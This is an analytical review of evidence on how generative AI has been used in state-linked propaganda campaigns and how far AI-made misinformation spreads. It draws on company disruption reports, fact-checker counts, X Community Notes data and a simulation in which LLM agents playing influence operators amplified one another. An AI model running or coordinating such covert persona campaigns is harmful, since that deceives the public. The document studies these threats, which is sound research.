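None of these changes would directly increase the number of people who see propaganda. Larger campaigns produce more posts, and better messages make each view more persuasive, but each post would reach more viewers only if operations that are harder to discover kept their accounts for longer. Most of the forecast could therefore come true without any campaign gaining influence. The forecast also covers only text, whereas many operators have since started using AI images, voices and video.

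### A propaganda site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a controlled test on a real campaign. It compared the output of a propaganda website with ties to Russia before and after the site adopted generative AI. The study is a quasi-experiment because the propagandists chose when to switch. Other changes around the same time, such as in the site's budget or the events in the news, could explain part of the difference.

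After it began using AI, the site produced more disinformation on a broader range of subjects. In a survey experiment by Wack and colleagues, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

This result is good for the propagandists, because a newsroom that publishes more usually has less time for each article, and this one expanded without becoming less convincing. The result is also more realistic than most laboratory findings. In the earlier comparison of GPT-3 with real propaganda, researchers wrote the prompts, but here the propagandists decided for themselves how to use the tool. The study supports the forecast of larger campaigns but not the forecast of more persuasive messages, since the articles were only as persuasive as before.

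The survey can't show how many people visited the site or shared its articles. The campaign may have gained a lot if the new subjects attracted people who had ignored the old ones, but it gained nothing if the extra articles only divided the same visitors among more pages.

### Graphika's nine campaigns

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) checked the 2023 forecast against nine campaigns in *Cheap Tricks*, which they wrote for Graphika, a company that investigates influence operations. They agree that AI has made campaigns faster and larger, but they found that the content was poor and real users responded little. They call the expectation of more sophisticated operations "largely overstated". They describe both the use of AI and the response for seven of the nine campaigns.

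| Campaign | Use of AI | Response |
|---|---|---|
| CopyCop (Russia) | Rewrites and translates news stories for a network that added over 200 websites in 2025 | Minimal engagement with its posts |
| Doppelgänger (Russia) | Articles for imitations of real news sites | Little outside existing pro-Kremlin communities |
| Operation Overload (pro-Russia) | Videos and voices that impersonate European officials | Little outside its own network |
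| Operation Undercut (pro-Russia) | Cartoons and videos attacking Moldova's president | Mostly from its own and allied accounts |
| Sneer Review (probably China) | Short posts and comments in several languages | Only artificial amplification |
| Shadow Play (pro-China) | Voice-overs and thumbnails for over 4,500 YouTube videos | 120 million views, few genuine comments |
| Celebrity channels (pro-India) | Fake audio of figures such as Oprah Winfrey | Rising views, few likes or comments |

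Some operators made basic mistakes. CopyCop's operators left instructions to the model in their headlines. Another network, Falsos Amigos, hid that its articles came from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN but left the CGTN logo on some of the pictures.

Much of the evidence of poor quality concerns stiff synthetic newsreaders, watermarked profile pictures and unconvincing celebrity voices, which the 2023 forecast did not cover. The sample probably also makes operators look clumsier than they are, because investigators find careless campaigns more easily than careful ones.

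Technology companies reached a similar conclusion about 2024, a record year for elections. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy quote Meta's judgement that any effect of AI on those elections was "modest and limited in scope". They also cite Anthropic's figure that elections accounted for less than 0.5% of the use of its models, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. That figure is weak evidence about propaganda because it includes harmless questions about voting, and because one operator can write thousands of posts without adding noticeably to a large company's traffic.

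Shadow Play fits this pattern less well. Its 30 or so channels had a combined 730,000 subscribers, and its videos averaged about 27,000 views each, far more than the other campaigns seem to have achieved. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy still say it failed to win organic engagement, because some videos had no comments and others had comments probably from fake accounts.

The views may have been fake as well. At the price the NATO centre's testers paid for fake views on X, 120 million would cost about €7,700, although YouTube views may cost more. But people often watch recommended videos without commenting, so a lack of comments doesn't prove that nobody watched. If only a tenth of the views were real, the network still had 12 million real views. Only YouTube has the records to check how many were real.

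Shadow Play also made videos for a platform that recommends them to strangers, and Kapoor and Narayanan's bottleneck thesis is weakest on that kind of platform. If Shadow Play's audience was real, the operation shows that cheap AI content can find viewers there. It would not show that cheap text can find readers in a network where people see what the accounts they follow reshare.

CopyCop's posts drew minimal engagement, yet VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, reported that the operation had achieved very high visibility. Both can be true if other people spread its stories much further than the operation's own accounts do. Researchers who count only engagement with those accounts would then miss most of the reach.

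### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who can't see how many people viewed a campaign often rate it by where it spread. The Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo proposed in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, has six categories:

1. The activity stays on one platform, in the community where it started.
2. It appears on several platforms but stays within its original communities, or it reaches new communities on only one platform.
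3. It reaches new communities on several platforms.
4. Media outlets outside social media carry it.
5. Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or some other concrete action, or to a call for violence.

The scale is practical because outsiders can apply it to public evidence. However, it doesn't measure belief, and its categories don't correspond to audience size. An article that 50 people read in a small online magazine can count as Category 4, while a YouTube network with 12 million real views would get no higher than Category 2 if its videos stayed on YouTube.

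OpenAI uses this scale to rate the operations it finds among its own customers. Its first such report, in May 2024, covered five operations, and none scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. The scores varied more widely in 2026.

| Activity | Main work that ChatGPT did | Visible result | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaigns on data centres and tariffs (June) | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | 1 |
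| Russian-run "Burke Institute" (August) | Posts promoting the institute's website | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| Iranian comments (October) | Batches of social media comments | Little engagement | 2 |
| Iranian articles (October) | Polished articles and pitches to editors | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Russian front in Latin America (October) | Reports to superiors, plus some fakes | Press coverage, official denials, a politician's reaction | 5 |

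### Free comments and copied articles

The June operations are an almost pure example of cheap text. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a social media team, probably at a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The team posed as ordinary Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising electricity bills. A second group wrote comments against US tariffs. One of its members called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. Related accounts that helped amplify the second group had few or no followers. ChatGPT produced many comments, but hardly anyone outside the operation responded to them.

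The data-centre team seems to have understood the difficulty of reaching an audience. Its planning documents discussed at length how to build believable Facebook personas, enter groups, use advertisements and learn what the recommendation system favours.

OpenAI may have been tempted to present its critics as foreign agents or to exaggerate the danger, because the team was attacking the data centres it depends on and accounts linked to the second group spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. It nevertheless gave the lowest possible rating and saw no sign that public opinion had shifted, which makes the rating more believable. The rating may be slightly too low for the data-centre campaign, whose posts OpenAI says appeared on several platforms.

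The August case shows that operators could get text for free before AI, by copying it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert body with an Israeli address and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that the operators had copied 34. They attributed one, on migration, to an Australian professor of food chemistry.

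OpenAI found that ChatGPT had written promotional posts and replies and designed logos for Telegram channels, while the articles and country reports on the institute's website came from other sources. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* therefore overstates AI's role when it says the operators used ChatGPT to build the institute, including its papers. The Council is a think tank whose own experts appeared on the list without their consent.

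The institute published articles to make itself look real, and it hardly mattered whether anyone read them. Copied articles served that purpose for free. Musser's cost model compares machine text with a hand-written post that costs $0.44, but an operator who would otherwise copy articles saves almost nothing by generating them. AI helps such an operator mainly by making the copying harder to recognise, as when CopyCop rewrites news stories instead of reprinting them.

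### Why faked leaks and placed articles went further

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian case that the company named "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center. The centre posed as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the centre's published work seems to have been original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians.

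The operators also faked recordings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes an audio clip in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appears to insult Ecuadorians. In May, during protests in Bolivia, the group released a recording of a supposed water company employee saying that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government issued a denial, so officials evidently thought the story worth answering, but the denial doesn't show how many people believed it.

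The Category 5 rating came from an episode in Peru, which OpenAI learned about from a report that the operators had written with ChatGPT. The operators claimed to have emailed schools while posing as a regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. A Polish outlet then covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera.

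AI contributed little to this episode, which needed a plausible email and a subject that already angered many Poles. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that in most cases OpenAI didn't see the operators using its models to make campaign material. OpenAI also warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. News reports confirm the school event and the politician's reaction, but the evidence that the operators caused them comes partly from a memo the operators wrote.

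The Iranian case allows a better comparison, because the same operators used the same model for two kinds of writing. Their comments drew little notice, but real outlets published their articles under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a similar result from another operation a year and a half earlier. That actor's comments about a Chinese dissident, written with ChatGPT, attracted no substantial engagement, while mainstream Latin American news outlets published its Spanish articles against the United States. In both cases the model made all the writing easy to produce, but only the articles came with an existing audience.

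OpenAI says that across the 30 covert operations it has exposed since 2024, those that get material into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. The ratings are poor evidence for this, because an article in a news outlet scores a 4 by definition. The Iranian articles often got few comments or reactions, much like the Iranian comments. Placement in a real outlet can also mean very little. One of the invented journalists posted on Daily Kos, an American political site, in a community section where anyone can sign up and no editor reviews posts in advance.

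The invented authors also got into outlets that had gatekeepers. NPR reports that NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of them in Middle East Monitor, a British publication. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who worked on the study of the Russian propaganda site, told NPR that AI had made the language seem authentic enough for legitimate outlets, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. This fits the forecast that models would make up for a propagandist's weak command of a language. It also qualifies the bottleneck thesis, because better writing gave these operators access to readers who would otherwise have been harder to reach.

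That route depends on quality, and volume helps little, because an editor who accepts one article a week from a contributor won't accept a hundred, however little they cost to produce.

### Who uses the models, and for what

The forecast about hired firms fits many of these cases. OpenAI thinks the Iranian operation was probably commercial. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy suspect the same of Sneer Review, partly because its accounts argued for opposing sides. But governments paid private firms for influence operations well before ChatGPT. The cases show that such firms use AI, but not that AI is the reason they were hired.

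Evidence that the number of propagandists has grown is weaker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of its Claude models from December 2025 to August 2026, describes nine cases of influence operations. The Florida radio station WDBO reports that they came from Russia, Iran and Turkey and from across the Persian Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe, a wider range of origins than in OpenAI's 2026 cases. But Turkey and Saudi Arabia were already running very large operations on Twitter before language models were useful for this work, so the list doesn't prove that cheap text has created new operators. Anthropic also says it chose cases that were notable or new, so their number doesn't measure how common such operations are.

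Some of the groups that Anthropic found created hundreds of accounts posing as ordinary people, then used them to push one political view for a week. The company assesses what AI adds to misuse in terms of speed, scale and depth. By these criteria, AI could help an influence operation a great deal even if the operation reached no additional readers.

*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026), published by the national security publication Lawfare, assesses the evidence. Renée DiResta helped write the 2023 forecast, so she is in effect assessing her own predictions. She concludes that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether they sway public opinion remains an open question. All the investigators agree about quantity, but DiResta is more impressed by the quality than Sadek and Fulde-Hardy were a year earlier. Some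 of the difference probably comes from the material, because the worst examples Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found were videos and pictures, while the Iranian articles were polished text.

DiResta's examples also show that operators now use AI for much more than writing posts. Iran's state propagandists had Claude help them write the guiding principles of their influence campaigns and prepare the Supreme Leader's funeral. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used Claude to produce articles in quantity. In OpenAI's cases, operators asked ChatGPT to write progress reports, format spreadsheets and produce code that logs in to several platforms automatically. The forecast that AI would make existing work more efficient has held up well, but much of that work is office administration, and doing it faster doesn't bring a campaign more viewers.

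New tactics have been fewer. Goldstein and colleagues expected persuasive one-on-one chatbots, but none of the 2026 cases above depended on one. OpenAI found one apparently new approach in the data-centre campaign. The campaign's operators posed as Chinese immigrants in America and used ChatGPT to write messages to a YouTuber, urging that a former Chinese police officer in the United States speak about the failures of American policy. If the YouTuber had agreed, the operators would have gained a real person's audience with a few messages.

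Chatbots have also spread propaganda without any operator controlling them. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated falsehoods from the video, which the article links to Russia. It argues that a chatbot gives such claims a credibility that no social media post could match. If so, chatbots can increase both the reach and the persuasive effect of propaganda. The importance of this case depends on how many people asked about Talarico and got a false answer, which only the companies can count.

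### Whether AI makes operations harder to find

Goldstein and colleagues also expected AI to make propaganda harder to discover. In several of these cases it made discovery easier. OpenAI began by investigating AI-generated social media posts and uncovered the whole Burke Institute. The Dark Clark operators used ChatGPT to save work on reports to their superiors, and Linvill told NPR that this helped get them caught. An AI company can read what an operator asks for, including plans that never appear in public. Anthropic says it may see an operation "while the operation is still being built".

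However, these are all operations that somebody caught, and the ones that would confirm the forecast are those that stay hidden. An operator can avoid an AI company's scrutiny by running an open model on its own machines. In February 2026, OpenAI described a Chinese strategy for "cyber special operations" that it says emphasises this approach. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, report on campaigns that ran on modified Chinese open models and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could observe from its own records. As more operators do this, the companies' reports will cover a shrinking share of operations, run by less careful operators.

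A company that catches an operator may still see only part of its work. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation aimed at Africa and Britain that used other companies' tools to make its videos. OpenAI had already exposed the operation a year earlier, but neither the publicity nor the loss of its accounts had stopped it.

The companies also have a commercial interest in how the cases look. Catching an operation shows that their safeguards work, and giving it a low rating suggests that their products do little harm. Outsiders need data from the platforms to check these judgements, and that data is increasingly difficult to get. In October 2026, for example, people claimed that Ukrainian strikes on the Russian technology company Yandex had silenced Russian bots. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, found that the evidence didn't show this,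 and that shrinking access to data made such claims harder to check.

A campaign that reaches millions of people usually leaves public traces, such as fact-checks, news stories or official denials, whatever model its operators used. An undiscovered operation is therefore more likely to be small, or to have hidden who ran it while its stories circulated openly.

### Changing the conversation

Storm-1516, a Russian campaign, shows how far invented stories can travel when other people spread them. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) presents an interview with Linvill and Patrick Warren, who had also worked on the propaganda site study. Linvill, Warren and their colleagues followed 11 of the campaign's stories about the supposed extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. In one, he had a Bugatti sports car, and in another, his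 wife spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery.

The operators first publish an invented story online. They then have social media influencers introduce it to communities that want to believe it, much as a marketing company would. Finally, real people repeat the story without knowing where it came from. This resembles the QAnon networks, where a few people produce material and many willingly spread it, except that here an outside operator supplies the material.

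Each story contained a word, such as "yacht", that people had almost never used in connection with Zelenskyy. The researchers measured the share of X posts mentioning him that also contained that word. For "yacht", the share was close to zero in the weeks before the story appeared, so they could attribute the later rise to the story. In the week after a story came out, posts about it made up an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy.

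This is much stronger evidence of reach than a Breakout rating, but the count includes people who mocked or corrected a story, since they used the same words. The researchers also chose stories that were already well documented, which had probably spread further than most. The 8% is a share of posts rather than of the audience, and some posts have many more readers than others.

Linvill argues that the operators want to change what people talk about, not what they believe. Politicians may then mistake the talk for public opinion. A campaign could gain influence this way even if no reader believed the story, although the count on X can't show whether any politician was misled.

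The 11 stories appeared over about a year and a half, or one every seven weeks. They may have needed forged evidence as well as text, and Storm-1516 produced other stories too. But at 2024 prices for a news article, writing one version of each would have cost $165 with the Chinese content service and about one cent with Gemini. Saving $165 would have made no noticeable difference to a campaign that already had influencers to spread its stories and communities ready to repeat them.

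## How much AI-made misinformation people share and how far it travels

Storm-1516's stories spread because ordinary people repeated them. If cheap AI material were supplying these people with stories, it should make up a growing share of what they pass on, whoever produced it. Two public records allow a partial test of this. European fact-checkers count how many of the falsehoods they investigate involve AI, and X publishes the corrections its users write for misleading posts.

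### The fact-checkers' count

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network, asks its member fact-checkers every month how many articles they published and how many dealt with content created or manipulated using AI. It began counting AI content in March 2023. The share of articles dealing with such content reached 8% in January 2025, a record at the time, according to EDMO's *Disinformation in January suggests that the EU overturns national elections* (2025). It was 15% in September 2026, according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026), but it had been higher in between.

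| Month | Fact-checking articles | Articles on AI content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1,642 | 128 | 8% |
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| January 2026 | 1,633 | 325 | 20% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| April 2026 | 1,644 | 236 | 14% |
| May 2026 | 1,558 | 175 | 11% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

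The peaks came in months of dramatic news. EDMO's *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe* (2026) describes AI videos of protests, a train accident and a snowfall. Much of this material was made for profit. The Spanish fact-checker Maldita found a network of TikTok accounts that made money from AI videos of protests in several countries.

The share then fell by nearly half between March and May. EDMO's *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026) suggests two possible reasons why it began to fall. There were fewer crises, and OpenAI had discontinued its video app Sora. If the second reason is right, less AI misinformation spreads when it is harder to make. But the share rose again in June, even without Sora. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) links this rise to a craze for AI videos of football fans. News events therefore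 seem to explain the changes in the share better than the loss of Sora does.

### What the selection does to the figure

Fact-checkers choose what to investigate, so their figure doesn't measure how much of what people see or share is AI-made. They have little reason to debunk a post that nobody noticed, so the count probably misses most AI material that fails to spread. The group of fact-checkers also varies from month to month. EDMO told the EESC, an EU advisory body, that it sends its questionnaire to 55 organisations, but only 32 to 38 contributed in the months shown above.

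The number of articles also depends on how many fact-checkers there are to write them. Between January 2025 and September 2026, the monthly number of articles on AI content rose by 107, while the number of all other articles fell by 224. These counts are consistent with AI falsehoods replacing other falsehoods, as the view that misinformation was never scarce predicts. They are equally consistent with AI falsehoods adding to the total and leaving the same staff with less time for everything else.

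Several organisations can also check the same story. In October 2025, fact-checkers in eight countries found the false claim that Hamburg had banned music lessons in state schools for religious reasons. A picture needs no translation, so one AI image could easily lead to more fact-checking articles than one written claim.

Using a different method, ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) found AI involved in 291 of 867 claims (34%) for April 2026, when EDMO's share was 14%. The report covers the whole world, takes its claims from a Google database of fact-checks and uses an AI model to sort them. Either figure may describe its own sample fairly, but neither measures how much of the misinformation in circulation involves AI.

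EDMO also lists the falsehoods that circulated most widely, based on its members' reports. In October 2025, AI content accounted for only 12% of the articles but three of the four top stories, according to EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025). Those three stories showed a hurricane, the theft at the Louvre and Zelenskyy in platform shoes. In August, the most viral claim was an AI picture of European leaders waiting in a White House corridor (EDMO, 2025). So a few AI images can spread widely even when most of the falsehoods that fact-checkers find don't involve AI.

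### Conspiracy theories with and without AI

EDMO doesn't count conspiracy communities separately, but its data for some months give an idea of what AI adds to their material. In May 2026, after a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, people across Europe shared the claim that the outbreak was staged, while others said that COVID-19 vaccines had caused it or that drug companies had created the virus and had a vaccine ready. EDMO's *Hantavirus disinformation rekindles COVID and vaccines conspiracy theories* (2026) ranks the staged-outbreak story among the month's four most widely circulated, yet the AI share that month was the lowest in the table after January 2025.

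Some of those posts may have contained AI text that nobody recognised. But most of the claims were old ones about COVID-19, reused for a new virus, and people who already knew them needed little help to write them again. This fits the view that text was never scarce.

Pictures may differ from text because anyone can write that a space mission was fake, but before image generators, few people could produce footage that seemed to prove it. When NASA launched its Artemis II mission in April 2026, people used AI to make false material supporting the old theory that the moon landings never happened. In December 2025, people used AI images to support the claim that Muslims were attacking Christmas markets. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026) connects such claims with the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory about immigration.

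Even here, people could often use real images out of context for free instead of AI images. EDMO repeatedly describes the leading stories as a mixture of the two. For instance, people exaggerated farmers' protests with both AI content and old videos of unrelated events. AI adds most when no suitable old footage exists.

AI can also help a conspiracy theory without generating any content. During the war on Iran in March 2026, a rumour spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) reports that people dismissed genuine footage of him as AI-generated. Because people knew that such videos could be fake, believers could reject evidence that he was alive.

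### Misleading posts on X

The best data on resharing come from Community Notes, X's system for letting users correct one another. X shows a note to everyone only if people with differing views rate it as helpful. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) collected 82,076 posts that had received such notes between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model, Gemma 3, to identify which notes referred to AI-generated content.

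It found 6,024 posts with AI content, or 7.3%. This is close to the 8% that EDMO recorded at the end of the same period, although different groups produced the two figures using different methods.

| Characteristic | AI-made posts | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| With an image | 54% | 43% |
| With a video | 33% | 26% |
| Without media | 13% | 30% |
| About politics | 39% | 47% |
| About entertainment | 19% | 10% |
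| About health | 4% | 11% |
| Low believability | 77% | 62% |
| Average number of followers | 596,041 | 881,884 |
| Average age of account | 6.9 years | 8.3 years |
| Posts in the data per author | 1.4 | 2.4 |

AI-made posts were more often entertaining and less often about health, a frequent subject of conspiracy theories. Drolsbach and colleagues say they came from smaller accounts, but those accounts still averaged nearly 600,000 followers. A few very large accounts probably raise the averages for both groups, and users are more likely to write notes for posts that many people see. The low number of posts per author doesn't suggest that a few accounts mass-produced the AI posts that drew notes.

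Gemma rated how believable the posts were, and had been told that every post was misleading. Three people checked a sample by comparing posts in pairs and mostly agreed with its ratings. The ratings suggest that many of these posts were fakes that few people would believe. After adjustment for other differences, moderately believable posts received fewer reposts than posts with low believability. People may have shared some of the least believable posts as jokes.

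### How much AI text the counts could miss

Both counts include AI content only when somebody notices the AI and mentions it. Corrections of fake photographs mention AI because it is usually the reason the photograph is misleading, but a correction of a false written claim explains why the claim is wrong and has little reason to mention that the author used a chatbot. Nearly all of EDMO's examples of AI content are images, videos or doctored speech.

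The X data show the same imbalance. The figures in the table, combined with the number of posts, imply that about 9% of posts with an image or video involved AI-made content, compared with only 3% of posts without media. That 3% isn't all AI text, because some of those posts linked to a deepfake, a realistic AI imitation of a person, on another site.

The data contain about 23,700 posts without media, which sets a limit on how much this could change the result:

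| AI share among posts without media | AI share among all misleading posts |
|---|---|
| 3%, as measured | 7% |
| 9%, as for posts with images or videos | 9% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 100% | 35% |

The undercount could therefore be small or very large. These figures also leave out AI-written captions on real photographs, which could raise the total.

Readers can't fill the gap by judging the text themselves. If a checker detects some AI texts and mistakes some human ones for AI, the result is

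**measured share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate**

Participants in Loth and colleagues' test distinguished human from AI text with 58.4% accuracy. If they were equally accurate on both kinds, they mistook 41.6% of the human text for AI. At those rates, they would report an AI share of 42% if there were no AI text, and 45% if the true share were 20%.

Suppose a software detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 5% of human text. It would flag 22% of posts if AI wrote 20% of them, which is close enough, but 7% if AI wrote only 2%. A researcher who knew both error rates could correct for them, but the rates may change with each new model and with the language and length of the posts.

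AI companies could make AI-made misinformation easier to count by marking their models' output. EU DisinfoLab, an organisation that tracks disinformation, reports that EU transparency rules for AI content have applied since 2 August 2026, and that Anthropic plans to mark Claude's text with patterns that depend on a secret key. Companies must also offer public tools for checking whether content came from their systems, but only some have done so.

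Such marks work poorly on short posts. Suppose a secret key divides all words into two equal groups, and the model picks from the first group 65% of the time, while a human writer does so 50% of the time. A 40-word post by the model would contain about 26 words from that group, but about one in 25 human posts of that length would contain at least as many by chance. An 800-word article by the model would contain about 520, and a human article of that length would almost never contain that many. Operators who run open models can also avoid the marks.

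### Reposts per post and per view

On average, the AI-made posts on X received 17% more reposts, 48% more likes and 40% more impressions (X's count of how often a post appears on someone's screen) than other misleading posts. After Drolsbach and colleagues adjusted for topic, tone, believability, media, account size and other characteristics, the differences were 16% for reposts, 19% for likes and 12% for impressions. They call AI-made misinformation "substantially more viral", which is strong wording for a 16% difference in reposts.

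Much of this advantage disappears when reposts are divided by impressions. AI-made posts received about 17% fewer reposts per impression than other posts in the unadjusted averages, and about 3% more in the adjusted figures. This calculation is rough because reposts bring new views, but it gives little reason to think that viewers were much more likely to repost AI-made posts. It also fits the earlier experiment in which people shared AI-written and human-written fake news at similar rates.

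Resharing on X was much rarer than in that experiment, where people said they would share about 12% of the stories. The posts averaged about 1,400 reposts and two million impressions each, or one repost per 1,460 impressions. An impression isn't the same as a reader, since people scroll past many posts, but the gap shows how poorly survey answers predict how much people reshare in a feed.

AI-made posts accounted for about 8.5% of the reposts in the data, so ordinary users reposted other misinformation roughly 11 times as often. If AI was producing misinformation they shared on a large scale by January 2025, it was mainly text that the notes didn't identify.

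The AI share has probably grown since then. If AI-made posts were now 15% of misleading posts on X, matching their share of EDMO's fact-checks, and each kept the same 17% advantage in reposts, they would account for about 17% of reposts. Nearly all of that increase would come from their greater number, since they would still account for 15% of reposts without the advantage.

The advantage may not apply to AI text. Only about 760 of the AI-made posts had no media, and Drolsbach and colleagues don't report a separate result for them. Whether or not AI was involved, posts with images received 30% more reposts than posts without media, and posts with videos received 46% more. An operator who wants more reshares might therefore gain more by adding a picture than by having a model write the text.

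The data also leave out posts that never became popular enough to attract a note. If an operator publishes 10,000 AI posts and one attracts a note, only that post enters the comparison. AI-made posts were reshared slightly more per post among misleading posts that were already popular, but the average for all AI-made posts could be much lower.

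## Whether AI can supply the amplification itself

In most of the campaigns described so far, models wrote the posts, while people, bought engagement or simple bots spread them. If models could also spread the posts, they would make it easier to reach people, which has looked harder than producing the text. A model might run fake accounts that reshare one another's posts, identify the people most likely to respond, or, as a chatbot, repeat a planted story to anyone who asks about it.

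### From bots to agents

Automated accounts existed long before language models, but most could only repeat what a person had scripted. In 2023 Yang and Menczer described a Twitter botnet that used ChatGPT to write its posts. At the time, such networks could still be identified because they posted the model's refusals.

An agent is a model connected to memory, software tools and an account, so besides writing, it can choose what to post, whom to follow and what to reshare. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, warn that one operator could run a "swarm" of thousands of agents, each posing as a different person. The agents would join online communities, stay for months and adjust their messages to people's reactions.

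Their first concern is false consensus. People partly judge a claim by how many others seem to accept it, and agreement persuades them more when it looks independent. Hundreds of agents with no visible connection could therefore make a fringe claim look widely held. People who see the claim could then find it more persuasive, and perhaps be more willing to reshare it, even if the posts reached nobody new.

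Schroeder and colleagues concede that earlier operations achieved little. One percent of Twitter users saw 70% of the Internet Research Agency's posts in 2016, and the posts had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They blame reliance on human labour, blunt messages and slow learning, and argue that language models remove these limits. But the results would have been the same if the agency's accounts had mainly attracted people who already agreed with them, and more labour would not have changed that.

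Faster learning also depends on an audience. The paper describes swarms that could run "millions of micro-A/B tests", in which agents try two versions of a message and keep the better one. Misleading posts on X got about one repost per 1,460 impressions in the data described earlier. A standard test needs about 34,000 views of each version to distinguish a message with that rate from one reposted twice as often. A million such tests would need nearly 70 billion views. Tests based on likes or clicks need fewer views because these are more common than reposts, but the views still have to come from real people.

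### Simulated operators, simulated users

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents would amplify one another without a person directing each step. The researchers built an imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten agents played influence operators trying to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's side and half against it.

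The team compared three versions of the campaign, running each ten times. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also met every five rounds to propose tactics, and a separate agent turned their proposals into a joint plan.

| Average result | Goal only | Teammates named | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' reshares that went to other operators | 83% | 96% | 95% |
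| Reshares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Size of cascade (a post with its reshares and comments) | 3.74 | 4.22 | 4.37 |

In the university's own account, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, Ballon (2026) presents the second column as the most striking result because simply naming the teammates worked almost as well as joint planning. However, the operators' instructions also said that they "must actively coordinate" with these accounts and that coordination was "not optional".

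The first column is better evidence that amplification can emerge by itself. Without a list of teammates or an order to work together, the operators reshared fellow operators 83% of the time, compared with the 18% expected if they had picked accounts at random. They probably did so because they recognised posts that served the same goal.

Ordinary users reshared the operators' posts 59% more often in the third version than in the first, which is the important figure for reach. The additional resharing did not come from a more varied audience. The cascades were also shallow: the longest chain of responses to a post averaged only 0.5 to 0.6 steps, so at least four in ten operator posts got no response. A run with 500 agents, 100 of them operators, showed the same differences between the three versions.

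The simulation can't show whether such a campaign would find an audience, because its design made the operators' posts hard to miss. Each agent in the network of 50 received up to 100 recommended posts a round, half of them from accounts it didn't follow. The operators made up a fifth of all accounts, and the platform never suspended any. Lohn and Musser estimate that supplying a fifth of the posts on Twitter would take about seven million accounts posting every hour. Orlando and colleagues say their results compare forms of coordination and do not estimate real-world impact.

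The simulated users also reshared too readily. Assuming all 40 saw every operator post once, they reshared 2% to 3% of what they saw, while misleading posts on X are reshared in about 0.07% of impressions. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, told Ballon that automated campaigns are "already technically possible". The simulation supports this claim about what operators can run, but provides little evidence of how real users would respond.

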